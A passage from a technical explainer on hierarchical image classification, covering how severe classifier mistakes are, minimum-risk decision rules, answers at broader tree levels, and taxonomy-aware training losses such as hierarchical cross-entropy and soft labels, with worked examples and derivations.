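The third kind includes mistakes that are wild in the ordinary sense. Vasudevan and colleagues used the network's own features to find the images most similar to some of these. In one case, the network mistook a hammer for a shovel, apparently because it gave more weight to the pose and setting than to the tool itself. All ten of the nearest images showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other validation photograph showed a hammer in that position.

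Distance on the WordNet tree matched the panel's categories only loosely. When the true and predicted classes shared a parent, the panel called 80.9% of the mistakes fine-grained. When their closest shared ancestor was three steps up, it still called 54.3% fine-grained. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart, and the panel also called confusing them a fine-grained mistake.

The same panel then reviewed Greedy Soups, a more accurate model with 90.9% top-1 accuracy. It made 249 real mistakes, of which 35.7% were major. The difference from ViT-3B's 40.7% was not statistically significant. The number of major mistakes fell from about 150 to about 90. This resembles what Bertinetto and colleagues saw in older networks. However, with only two models and a few hundred mistakes, the comparison could easily miss a modest change in the share of major mistakes.

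### Evidence that severe mistakes fall faster

Peychev and colleagues automated the panel's method, which let them compare far more models. Their program first accepts answers that match any approved label or name a broader class containing the labelled one. It then tries to match each remaining mistake to one of the kinds of cause in the table above, and counts those it can't match as severe failures.

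Across the 962 models, the share of mistakes that were severe failures fell as accuracy rose. For artifacts, it fell about three times as steeply above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy, which only the best networks had reached by 2019. Models trained on more images also had a smaller share of severe failures than equally accurate models trained on fewer images.

The program classifies mistakes more roughly than the panel does. It classed 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes as severe failures although the panel had found a category for each of them, and it chose the same category as the panel for 73% of the rest. When several explanations fit, it always picks the mildest. It also measures something different from the panel's "major" rating, because a mistake can have an obvious explanation and still look absurd.

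This result and the unchanged distribution of LCA heights may both be right. Peychev and colleagues found that as models improve, answers naming another object in the picture make up a growing share of apparent mistakes, up to 60%. Many of those answers have large LCA heights, so they could have kept the average height up while the real mistakes became milder. Testing this would require recalculating the heights without the acceptable answers, and no published version of the comparison seems to do so.

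### Vision-language models

Many current systems learn from pictures paired with text instead of a fixed list of classes, so the flat penalty over ImageNet's classes did not shape them in the same way. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 39 such models with 36 trained on ImageNet's labels. It measured severity with a version of LCA distance that depends on how specific the shared group is, instead of counting levels. With the vision-language models included, the rankings by accuracy and by severity no longer always agreed. The 2012 decision to drop the hierarchical score was based on that agreement.

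*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 vision-language models on questions about organisms and measured how many taxonomic ranks separated each wrong answer from the truth. The model with the mildest mistakes averaged 2.22 ranks but came 12th in accuracy. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model from 2024, had the second-worst average, 2.99. More accurate models tended to make milder mistakes (the rank correlation between accuracy and severity was −0.66), with clear exceptions. The averages leave out answers that didn't name an identifiable group. Less accurate models gave more of these, which may make their mistakes look milder than they were.

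Other recent figures come from models that researchers had already adjusted to respect a hierarchy. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), for instance, reports severities of about 2.5 on a food tree of height 4, using prompts written to take the hierarchy into account. There seem to be no published measurements of mistake severity on ImageNet for the leading general-purpose models of 2026.

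## Can the costs be applied when the model decides, without changing training?

Engineers can apply the minimum-risk rule to an already trained network by choosing the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. Deng, Berg and colleagues did this in 2010 with classifiers that were usually wrong. In 2021 Karthik and colleagues applied it to deep networks, which are much more accurate and confident. That confidence limits how much the rule can change their predictions.

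### The minimum-risk rule

The expected cost of answering $k$ is the cost of that answer for each possible true class $j$, weighted by the probability of $j$:

$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j$$

Karthik and colleagues used LCA heights as the costs and answered with the class that has the smallest $R(k)$.

Suppose a tree has two groups, flower and vehicle. Flower contains rose and tulip, and vehicle contains car and bus. Confusing two members of a group costs 1, and confusing a flower with a vehicle costs 2. For one blurry photograph, a network gives these probabilities:

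| Answer | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.35 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.25 |
| Tulip | 0.05 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 = 1.55 |
| Car | 0.28 | 0.32 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.12 |
| Bus | 0.32 | 0.28 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.08 |

The rule outputs "bus", although rose is the most probable class. The two vehicles have a combined probability of 0.60, so the photograph probably shows a vehicle, and bus is the more likely of the two.

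If the probabilities are accurate, then out of 100 such photographs, "rose" would be right for 35, mildly wrong for 5 and severely wrong for 60. "Bus" would be right for 32, mildly wrong for 28 and severely wrong for 40. Under the rule, the model answers "bus", which would mean three fewer right answers and 20 fewer severe mistakes.

### Why a confident network keeps its answer

Karthik and colleagues proved that when one class has a probability above 0.5, the minimum-risk rule always selects that class, whatever the shape of the tree.

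Call the class with more than half the probability $i$, and let $j$ be any other class. Let $h$ be the height of their lowest common ancestor. Whether $i$ or $j$ is the cheaper answer depends on the true class:

- If the true class is $i$, answering $i$ costs 0 and answering $j$ costs $h$, so $i$ is cheaper by $h$.
- If it is another class under the same ancestor, answering $i$ costs at most $h$ and answering $j$ costs at least 0, so $i$ is more expensive by at most $h$.
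- If it is outside that ancestor, both answers cost the same, because $i$ and $j$ join the true class at the same point in the tree.

The first case has probability $p_i$ and the second has probability at most $1 - p_i$. Therefore

$$R(i) - R(j) \le h(1 - p_i) - h\,p_i = h(1 - 2p_i)$$

which is negative whenever $p_i$ is above 0.5. Since this holds for every $j$, no other class can have a lower expected cost than $i$.

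The rule can therefore change the top answer only on photographs where no class has more than half the probability. Karthik and colleagues observed that deep networks give their top class more than half the probability on a significant number of test photographs. The theorem doesn't restrict the order of the remaining classes, so the rule can still reorder them.

### Small gains at the top, large ones further down

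Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) reran the comparison in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* as a baseline for their own training method. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with cross-entropy and applied both decision rules to its probabilities. They averaged the figures over three training runs.

| Test bed and rule | Top-1 error (%) | Distance@1 | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
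|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, most probable class | 30.60 | 2.16 | 5.67 | 7.17 |
| tieredImageNet-H, minimum risk | 30.67 | 2.14 | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| iNaturalist-19, most probable class | 36.44 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 3.25 |
| iNaturalist-19, minimum risk | 36.51 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.86 |

The top-1 error barely moves. Hierarchical distance@1 falls by about 1% on tieredImageNet-H and 2% on iNaturalist-19, while distance@5 falls by 13% and 33%.

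The effect on the top answer is similarly small for other networks. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023), tried the rule with nine architectures on iNaturalist-19. It lowered distance@1 from 1.56 to 1.51 for the least accurate network and from 0.52 to 0.51 for the most accurate. It helped more when they trained ResNet-18 on only ten labelled images per species, which gave an accuracy of about 25%. Distance@1 then fell from 2.34 to 2.23, or nearly 5%. This fits the theorem, since a network with so little training data probably gives one class more than half the probability on fewer images.

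The large improvement in the ranking needs a more cautious reading. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.60 to rose, 0.20 to car, 0.18 to bus and 0.02 to tulip. Ranking by expected cost instead of probability changes the top two from rose and car to rose and tulip, because tulip is the mistake with the lowest cost if the photograph shows a rose. If it does show a rose, distance@2 falls from 1 to 0.5. But the chance that the top two include the true class also falls, from 80% to 62%. A list ordered by expected cost is useful for finding close substitutes for the top answer, as in image search, but less useful for finding out what else the photograph might show.

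An experiment by Karthik and colleagues supports this reading. They shuffled the classes at random among the leaves of the tree, so that closeness in the tree no longer reflected resemblance, and the rule still greatly reduced distance@k. They took this as evidence that the rule is robust to a poor hierarchy, because the top answers stay mostly the same. The result also suggests that much of the ranking gain comes from the rule using the same tree as the measure. A network's list can score well even if the network hasn't learned which classes look alike, as long as its top answer is usually right.

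### Answering with a broader class

A classifier that can't identify a dog's breed could answer "dog". *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) motivates this approach with the example of a brain scan for which a network gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumours. A standard selective classifier, which gives no answer when no class is probable enough, might give none here. But the three probabilities add up to 0.99, so "malignant" would be a well-supported answer.

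Penalties based on the height of the lowest common ancestor (LCA) give no advantage to a broader answer such as "dog". The LCA of "dog" and "husky" is "dog" itself, so in a tree where "dog" has height 1, answering "dog" for a husky gets a penalty of 1, the same as naming the wrong breed. Guessing a specific breed gets no higher penalty, and none if the guess is right. Methods that allow broader answers therefore need another way to weigh correctness against detail.

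*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) proposed choosing the level of the hierarchy by trading specificity for accuracy when the classifier is unsure. Their algorithm, DARTS, gives each node $n$ of the tree the score

$$(I(n) + \lambda)\, p(n)$$

Here $p(n)$ is the total probability of the classes under the node, and $I(n)$ is the information in the answer, which is larger when the node contains fewer classes. In the four-class tree, $I(n)$ is 2 bits for "rose", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for the root, "object". The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to correctness, and engineers tune it on held-out photographs to reach a target accuracy. With the probabilities from the first example, the best answer is "rose" at $\lambda = 0$, "vehicle" at 1 and "object" at 2.

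Goren and colleagues use a simpler procedure called Climbing. It starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until the total probability of the current node reaches a threshold. In one example, a network wrongly labels a photograph "golden retriever" with a probability of 0.29. With any threshold above 0.29, Climbing gives a broader answer that is correct.

An alternative, Max-Coverage, picks the most specific node anywhere in the tree whose probability reaches the threshold. In the four-class example with a threshold of 0.5, it answers "vehicle", at 0.60. Climbing starts from rose, passes flower at 0.40, and ends at "object", which is certainly true but uninformative. However, climbing has the advantage that raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the photograph shows a rose, Max-Coverage gives the correct answer, "rose", at a threshold of 0.3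 but a wrong one, "vehicle", at 0.5.

Goren and colleagues compared the procedures on 1,115 ImageNet models. They counted an answer as right if it was the true class or any group containing it. They also measured coverage, which is 1 for a single class, 0 for the root of the taxonomy and in between for other groups. One large network was wrong on 13% of photographs when it always named a class. With a threshold of 0.77, it was wrong on 4% and its coverage was 0.8.

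Raising the threshold traces a curve of error against coverage, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The table gives the average areas, multiplied by 1,000. The last column uses temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This corrects general overconfidence without changing which class is most probable.

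| Procedure | Unscaled | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Name a class or decline to answer | 42.27 | 41.16 |
| Max-Coverage | 39.99 | 37.21 |
| Climbing | 39.24 | 36.51 |

When Climbing, Max-Coverage and declining to answer all use scaling, Climbing improves on declining by 12.5% and Max-Coverage by 11.1%, so most of the benefit comes from allowing broader answers at all. Goren and colleagues' main result shows a wider gap, with a gain of almost 15% for Climbing and less than half that for Max-Coverage, but it uses scaling only for Climbing.

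The benefit is also smaller when severe mistakes count for more. When Goren and colleagues repeated the test with a penalty that depends on how specific a common ancestor the answer and the true class share, climbing's gain fell to 4.7%. This is plausible, because most of a good network's mistakes confuse closely related classes. Replacing "malamute" with "sled dog" turns a wrong answer into a right one, but the original mistake was mild.

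Users may care more about a guaranteed accuracy than about an area under a curve. For a target of 95%, Goren and colleagues find the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct for each of 5,000 labelled photographs, then choose a threshold high enough for about 95% of the photographs. Across the models, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for DARTS. At a target of 99%, average coverage (the share of detail kept) was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for DARTS. The guarantee depends on new photographs resembling the 5,000, so it may fail if the camera or location changes.

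### Different measures have different best answers

*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often choose a model's answers with a rule that isn't the best one for the measure they use to score them. The paper gives the best rule for each of several measures, assuming that the model's probabilities are correct.

One of these measures is tree distance, the number of steps along the tree from the answer to the true class. Its best rule is short enough to derive here. Suppose the current answer is some group, and $n$ is one of its subgroups. Moving the answer down to $n$ saves one step if the true class is under $n$ and adds one step if it isn't. The expected change is

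$$(1 - p(n)) - p(n) = 1 - 2p(n)$$

so moving down pays only when $p(n)$ is above 0.5. Two separate subgroups can't both pass that mark. The best answer is therefore the deepest node with a probability above 0.5. If each additional level of detail carries a charge of $c$ steps, the mark rises to $(1 + c)/2$.

Another measure, hierarchical F1, also allows answers that combine several nodes. It makes one list of the true class and all its ancestors, and another of the answer and all its ancestors. The score is twice the number of nodes the lists share, divided by the sum of their lengths. If the truth is "bus" and the answer is "vehicle", the lists are {bus, vehicle, object} and {vehicle, object}, and the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

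With the probabilities from the first example, four measures lead to four different answers:

| Measure | Best answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error (lower is better) | Rose | 0.65 |
| LCA height, single classes only (lower is better) | Bus | 1.08 |
| Tree distance, any node (lower is better) | Vehicle | 1.80 |
| Hierarchical F1, any combination (higher is better) | Rose or a vehicle | 0.67 |

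Plaud and colleagues tested their rules on ten pretrained ImageNet networks and on ResNet-18 networks trained with various losses. The rule designed for each measure almost always scored best on that measure, but its gains over the average of the other rules were mostly between 1% and 5%. The gains were small because every sensible rule gives the same answer when a network is nearly certain, which is similar to the reasoning behind the 0.5 theorem.

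Blurring the test photographs made the networks less certain, and the choice of rule then mattered more. For one photograph of a golden retriever, always naming the most probable class gave a wrong answer at the two strongest levels of blur. The best rule for hierarchical F1 gave the broader answer "hunting dog", which was correct. Choosing the deepest node with a probability above 0.5 gave "carnivore" at the strongest blur, which was also correct but much vaguer.

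### Adding a coarse classifier

All of these rules rearrange the probabilities from one network. Jain and colleagues bring in new information by training a second network only on the parent groups, such as the 72 genera that contain iNaturalist-19's 1,010 species. They leave the species network unchanged, multiply each species' probability $q_i$ by the second network's probability $r$ for its genus, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

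$$s_i = \frac{q_i\, r_{\text{parent}(i)}}{\sum_j q_j\, r_{\text{parent}(j)}}$$

In the four-class example, suppose the second network gives vehicle 0.7 and flower 0.3. The probability of rose falls from 0.35 to 0.19 and that of bus rises from 0.32 to 0.41, so bus becomes the answer.

If the second network gives the correct group the highest probability, the true class never loses probability. The denominator is an average of the group probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest, which is the true group's. If the network gives a wrong group the highest probability, the true class can lose probability, and a right answer can become a wrong one.

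The improvement in the top answer is larger than the minimum-risk rule achieves:

| Test bed and method | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19, one network | 36.44 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| iNaturalist-19, with coarse network | 35.33 | 2.15 | 0.76 |
| tieredImageNet-H, one network | 30.64 | 7.07 | 2.17 |
| tieredImageNet-H, with coarse network | 29.81 | 6.95 | 2.07 |

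Top-1 error and mistake severity fall together on both datasets, so the lower severity doesn't come from adding mild mistakes. On iNaturalist-19, adding a third network for the next level up lowered distance@1 slightly further, to 0.74, but using every level brought it back to 0.76. The highest levels have only a few broad groups, so they do little to narrow down the species.

Jain and colleagues also tried the formula without a second network, adding up the species probabilities to get the genus probabilities. Distance@1 was then 0.86 on iNaturalist-19 and 2.19 on tieredImageNet-H, almost the same as without the formula, so the improvement in the top prediction comes from the second network. It's less clear that this network has to be coarse, because combining two networks trained on the same classes often improves accuracy too, and Jain and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

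The case for a coarse network is stronger when detailed labels are scarce. Non-experts can often recognise a broad group even if they can't divide it into species. When only ten images per class had species labels but every training image had a genus label, adding the coarse network raised accuracy from 24.8% to 33.3% and cut distance@1 from 2.34 to 1.22. Part of that gain comes from the genus labels, which the species network wasn't trained on. The method only loosely counts as leaving training unchanged, because it requires training a second network. Both networks must also run on every photograph.

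### Reliable probabilities and known costs

A decision rule can only be as good as the probabilities it uses. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities in theory, but large networks are often overconfident. In the first example, if the network's scores were five times too large, the same photograph would get 0.51 for rose, 0.32 for bus and 0.17 for car. The minimum-risk rule would then choose "rose" despite the evidence for a vehicle.

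The networks in these experiments were fairly well calibrated. Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence in its answers and how often it was right. After ordinary cross-entropy training, the gap was 1.6 percentage points on tieredImageNet-H and 4.3 on iNaturalist-19, and temperature scaling reduced the second figure to 1.4. The gap also tended to narrow when they summed the probabilities within broader groups, which is encouraging for rules that depend on those sums. But some taxonomy-aware losses damage calibration so badly that the minimum-risk rule makes the network's answers worse.

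However, average calibration is an incomplete check because it compares confidence with accuracy only for the top answer, while the expected cost depends on the probabilities of all 608 or 1,010 classes. A network can be well calibrated on average and still give far too little probability to a rare class with a high misclassification cost.

The rules also need a cost matrix. Training doesn't depend on it, so the same network can use different costs for a photo album and a breed register, and its owner can change them at any time. But someone has to choose the costs, and LCA height is only a convenient proxy.

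The choice matters more than the small gains on the test beds suggest, because the 0.5 theorem holds only for costs that follow a tree in this way. Suppose a network gives a mushroom a 0.95 probability of being edible and a 0.05 probability of being poisonous. If calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 100 and the opposite mistake costs 1, answering "edible" has an expected cost of 5 and answering "poisonous" has an expected cost of 0.95. The minimum-risk rule therefore selects "poisonous", even though "edible" is much more probable.

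## How can the hierarchy be built into the training loss?

The minimum-risk rule uses the taxonomy only after training, when the network's features are already fixed. Using the taxonomy during training could change those features, so that a network with too little evidence to name the breed might at least recognise a dog.

Training compares the network's output with a target, and the loss measures the mismatch. Bertinetto and colleagues sorted taxonomy-aware methods by which part of this process they change. Some change the target, for instance by giving beagle a little of the probability when the label is husky. Others keep the one-hot target and change the loss so that it penalizes some wrong outputs more than others. A third group changes the network, for instance so that it picks a group before it picks a class. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed a new loss, hierarchical cross-entropy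 (HXE), and a new target, taxonomic soft labels. The categories can overlap. For example, the loss in *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) spreads both the target and the prediction over every node of the tree.

A small tree can illustrate both proposals. Its root, object, splits into dog and vehicle. Dog contains husky and beagle, and vehicle contains motorcycle and truck. Confusing two classes in the same group is a mistake of LCA height 1, and confusing a dog with a vehicle is a mistake of height 2.

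The most obvious taxonomy-aware loss would be the expected LCA height of the network's answer. If a network gives a husky photo 0.6 for husky, this loss is 0.4 when the rest is on beagle and 0.8 when it is on motorcycle. But a network trained this way would learn to stop expressing doubt. Over many similar photographs with different labels, the average loss is $\sum_k p_k R(k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ and $R(k)$ is the expected cost of answering $k$. This is lowest when the class with the smallest $R(k)$ gets a probability of 1. Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases*, used an average of this kind to evaluate networks, but not to train them. HXE and soft labels avoid the problem by keeping the logarithm from cross-entropy.

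### Hierarchical cross-entropy

The probability of husky is the probability of dog multiplied by the probability of husky given that the photograph shows a dog. Both factors come from the network's ordinary class probabilities:

$$p(\text{dog}) = p_{\text{husky}} + p_{\text{beagle}}, \qquad p(\text{husky} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{p_{\text{husky}}}{p_{\text{husky}} + p_{\text{beagle}}}$$

Taking logarithms splits cross-entropy into a penalty for doubt about the group and a penalty for doubt about the breed:

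$$-\ln p_{\text{husky}} = -\ln p(\text{dog}) - \ln p(\text{husky} \mid \text{dog})$$

Cross-entropy gives the two terms equal weight. HXE gives less weight to terms lower in the tree:

$$L_{\text{HXE}} = -\sum_{n} e^{-\alpha\, \text{depth}(n)} \ln p(n \mid \text{parent of } n)$$

The sum covers the labelled class and all its ancestors except the root. A node's depth is its number of steps from the root. Engineers choose $\alpha$, and when it is 0, every weight is 1 and HXE is ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values give less weight to finer distinctions.

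With $\alpha = 0.5$, the group term has a weight of $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and the breed term $e^{-1} = 0.368$. The table compares three predictions for a husky photo.

| Prediction | Dog | Husky given dog | Cross-entropy | HXE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky 0.6, beagle 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Husky 0.6, motorcycle 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Husky 0.43, beagle 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

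HXE is lower than cross-entropy throughout, but only the comparison between predictions matters, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which prediction has the lowest loss. Cross-entropy is the same for the first two predictions, while HXE is about 40% lower for the one that puts the leftover probability on beagle.

The network in the last row wrongly answers "beagle", yet it has the same HXE as the one that correctly answers "husky" but leaves a probability of 0.4 on motorcycle. Training with HXE can therefore lead to more mistakes between breeds while reducing confusion between dogs and vehicles.

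Garg and colleagues showed that HXE is also a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies, one for each level of the tree. Here it becomes

$$L_{\text{HXE}} = -0.368 \ln p_{\text{husky}} - 0.239 \ln p(\text{dog})$$

where 0.239 is the difference between the two original weights. Training with HXE therefore resembles training one network to name the class and the group at the same time, with the group's probability always equal to the sum of its members'.

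### How HXE changes the push on each class

Differentiating this form of the loss gives the push on each score. The calculation is ours. With cross-entropy, training lowers a wrong class's score with a strength of $p_k$. With HXE at $\alpha = 0.5$, the strength on a husky photo depends on where the class is in the tree:

$$\text{vehicle classes: } 0.607\, p_k \qquad\qquad \text{beagle: } \left(0.607 - \frac{0.239}{p(\text{dog})}\right) p_k$$

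If 0.4 of the probability is on motorcycle, the downward push on its score is 0.24. If the 0.4 is on beagle instead, the push is 0.15.

The formula for beagle becomes negative when the total probability of dog is below 0.39, and training on a husky photo then raises the beagle score. Suppose the network gives husky and beagle 0.1 each and the two vehicles 0.4 each. One training step lowers both vehicle scores, raises the husky score and slightly raises the beagle score, with a strength of 0.06. Cross-entropy would lower the beagle score. Early in training, photos of one breed can therefore help a network recognise another breed as a dog, which may be useful when some breeds have few photos.

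The exponential weights become extreme in deep trees. The tree for tieredImageNet-H has a height of 13, and Bertinetto and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. A distinction 13 steps below the root has about 1/3 of the weight of a distinction at the top when $\alpha = 0.1$, about 1/400 when $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 1/49,000 when $\alpha = 0.9$. At 0.9, the lowest distinctions therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss.

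HXE's weights depend on depth, counted down from the root, whereas LCA height, the measure of mistake severity, is counted up from the leaves. The two disagree when some branches are longer than others. Suppose husky and beagle are three steps below the root, while motorcycle and truck are two. Confusing the two breeds or the two vehicles gives an LCA height of 1 in either case. But with $\alpha = 0.5$, HXE gives the final distinction a weight of 0.22 for the dogs and 0.37 for the vehicles.

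### What HXE learns with unlimited data

Surprisingly, HXE is lowest at the same point as cross-entropy, where the network predicts the true probability of each class.

Take a group of photographs that look alike, and let $q$ be the true shares of their labels. Since siblings have the same depth, they have the same weight, so we can collect the average loss by parent node. If $\lambda_n$ is the weight shared by the children of node $n$, the average is

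$$\sum_n \lambda_n\, q(n) \left[-\sum_{c} q(c \mid n) \ln p(c \mid n)\right]$$

where $c$ runs over the children of $n$. The bracket is an ordinary cross-entropy for choosing among those children, so it is lowest when $p(c \mid n)$ equals $q(c \mid n)$. A sufficiently flexible network can choose the proportions at each node independently and bring every bracket to its minimum. The weights then make no difference as long as they are positive. Multiplying the correct proportions along each path gives the correct probability for each class.

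Equal weights among siblings are essential. If the husky term had twice the weight of the beagle term, a network shown equal numbers of indistinguishable huskies and beagles would learn to assign probability 2/3 to husky and 1/3 to beagle.

Urbani and colleagues proved the result for HXE by writing the loss as a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the labelled class and its ancestors. They showed that such a loss is lowest at the true probabilities if and only if the weights add up to the same total along the path from every class to the root, as they do in HXE. Adding up cross-entropies at every level with equal weights is simpler but can fail. Suppose a husky label has three terms (husky, dog and animal) while a truck label has only two (truck and vehicle). For photographs with an even chance of being labelled husky or truck, the average loss is then lowest at 0.6 for husky and 0.4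 for truck, so the network would favour huskies only because their branch has more levels.

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, HXE would therefore produce the same classifier as cross-entropy, so it can help only when at least one of these conditions is not met.

To illustrate limited flexibility, suppose a small network can handle a husky photo in only two ways. It can learn features that identify dogs well but breeds poorly, and give husky 0.55 and beagle 0.45. Or it can learn features that separate the breeds but confuse some dogs with vehicles, and give husky 0.6 and motorcycle 0.4. The first option has a cross-entropy of 0.60 and the second has 0.51, so ordinary training favours the second. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the HXE values are 0.22 and 0.31, so HXE favours the first. A larger network that could give husky a probability of 1 would reduce both cross-entropy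 and HXE to zero.

Limited data has a similar effect. With few photographs of each breed, a network can estimate the total probability of "dog" more reliably than the split between breeds, and HXE gives more weight to the total. Urbani and colleagues saw the clearest gains from hierarchical losses when training sets were small.

Two losses with the same minimum can still lead a network to learn different features, because their gradients can differ and engineers stop training after a limited number of steps. The theory does not guarantee that the features learned with HXE will produce milder mistakes on new photographs.

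### Taxonomic soft labels

Soft labels leave the cross-entropy formula alone and replace the one-hot target. The labelled class gets the most probability, and every other class gets an amount that falls exponentially with its distance from the label:

$$t_k = \frac{e^{-\beta\, d(k, y)}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta\, d(j, y)}}$$

Here $d(k, y)$ is the LCA height of classes $k$ and $y$ divided by the height of the whole tree, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example tree, husky is at a distance of 0 from itself, 0.5 from beagle and 1 from each vehicle. With $\beta = 4$:

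| Class | Distance from husky | $e^{-4d}$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | 1.000 | 0.853 |
| Beagle | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.115 |
| Motorcycle | 1 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

A very large $\beta$ makes the target almost one-hot, as in ordinary training. As $\beta$ approaches 0, all classes get nearly the same probability. Label smoothing also takes some probability from the labelled class, but it ignores the tree and gives every wrong class the same amount.

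Suppose a network gives a husky photo probabilities of 0.6 for husky, 0.38 for beagle and 0.01 for each vehicle. Its loss against this target is 0.69. If we swap the probabilities for beagle and motorcycle, the loss rises to 1.05. Soft labels therefore penalise confusions between distant classes more, as HXE does.

Unlike HXE, soft labels also penalise confidence in the right answer. A network that gives husky 0.97 and each other class 0.01 has a loss of 0.70, slightly more than the network that gives beagle 0.38. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.51 only when the network's output matches the target exactly. The gradient for each score is still $p_k - t_k$, so training lowers the beagle score when the network gives beagle more than 0.115 and raises it when the network gives it less.

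Bertinetto and colleagues suggested that the soft label can be read as a model of a human labeller's uncertainty between similar classes. But real uncertainty depends on the photograph, and every husky photo gets the same soft label, whether it shows the dog's face in sunlight or its back in fog. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy already learns real ambiguity from the labels, and soft labels add a fixed amount of uncertainty to that.

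They also interpreted the target as specifying how similarly the network should respond to different classes. They compared this with distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a large one's probabilities, although in distillation the large network supplies a separate target for each photograph.

### The same setting with hundreds of classes

In a tree with four classes, a $\beta$ of 4 gives husky 85% of the target. The same $\beta$ gives a very different result on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 classes.

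No distance exceeds 1, so each of the 607 wrong classes has a value of at least $e^{-4} = 0.0183$ before the division, compared with 1 for the labelled class. Together they have at least $607 \times 0.0183 = 11.1$. The labelled class therefore gets at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + 11.1} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8% of the target. The other 92% or more is on wrong classes.

Much of that probability may go to distant classes, because there are so many of them. If 300 classes are related to husky only through the root, each gets about 1/55 as much probability as husky, but together they get 5.5 times as much. The target still ranks classes by their closeness to husky, but it trains the network to assign most of the probability to classes unrelated to dogs.

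The difference in target probability between close relatives also becomes very small. If two classes meet at height 1 in this tree, their distance is 1/13, and the wrong class gets $e^{-4/13} = 0.74$ times the probability of the labelled one. The labelled class then gets at most 7.8%, in which case its sibling gets 5.7%. A network that misses either figure by two or three percentage points can predict the wrong class.

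Bertinetto and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 4 to 30. At 30, the sibling in this example gets a tenth as much target probability as the labelled class, and an unrelated class gets almost none. Garg and colleagues noted that small values of $\beta$ produce flat targets and low-confidence predictions. The same $\beta$ can soften the targets slightly on one dataset and heavily on another, depending on the number of classes and their positions in the tree.

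### What soft labels learn with unlimited data

HXE and soft labels differ most in what an ideal network would learn from them. We found no published derivation for soft labels, so the one below is ours.

Suppose a group of similar photographs has labels in the true shares $q$. Each label $j$ has its own soft target, and $T_{kj}$ is the probability that this target gives to class $k$. The average loss over the group is

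$$-\sum_j q_j \sum_k T_{kj} \ln p_k = -\sum_k \left(\sum_j T_{kj}\, q_j\right) \ln p_k$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the average target. As *Dynamics to decision* (2026) shows in general, this is lowest when the two match. The ideal network therefore predicts

$$p_k = \sum_j T_{kj}\, q_j$$

This is a blurred copy of the true probabilities, with some of each class's probability moved to related classes. In the four-class tree with $\beta = 4$, the ideal network gives husky a probability of only 0.853 even when the photograph certainly shows a husky. This underconfidence is built into the loss, so more data won't correct it.

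The blurring can also change which class ranks first. The table reuses the probabilities from the blurry photograph of a flower or vehicle in the section on decision rules, with husky and beagle replacing the flowers and motorcycle and truck as the vehicles.

| Class | True probability | Ideal prediction, $\beta = 4$ | Ideal prediction, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.35 | 0.314 | 0.274 |
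| Beagle | 0.05 | 0.092 | 0.159 |
| Motorcycle | 0.28 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Truck | 0.32 | 0.312 | 0.291 |

Husky is still narrowly ahead at $\beta = 4$, but truck is ahead at $\beta = 2$. The lead changes at about $\beta = 3.8$. The minimum-risk rule also picks truck.

The resemblance to the minimum-risk rule has a simple explanation. In a tree where the sum in the soft-label formula is the same for every label, as it is here, the top class is the one with the largest $\sum_j q_j e^{-\beta d(k,j)}$. That is the same as the class with the lowest expected cost when the cost of answering $k$ for a true $j$ is

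$$C_{kj} = 1 - e^{-\beta\, d(k,j)}$$

When $\beta$ is small, this penalty is nearly proportional to distance, so the top class minimises expected LCA height. When $\beta$ is large, the penalty is nearly 1 for every mistake, so the top class is the most probable one. In an uneven tree the match is only approximate, because the sum is larger for labels with many close relatives, so those labels get less weight.

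An engineer who trains with cross-entropy or HXE can aim for the true probabilities and apply any cost matrix afterwards. Soft labels build one family of costs into the probabilities, so applying the minimum-risk rule to those probabilities would count the taxonomy twice. In theory, anyone who knows $T$ can reverse the blurring by solving linear equations. But with 608 classes and $\beta = 4$, the differences between siblings are so small that reversing it would greatly magnify even slight errors in the network's probabilities.

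### Replacing classes with vectors

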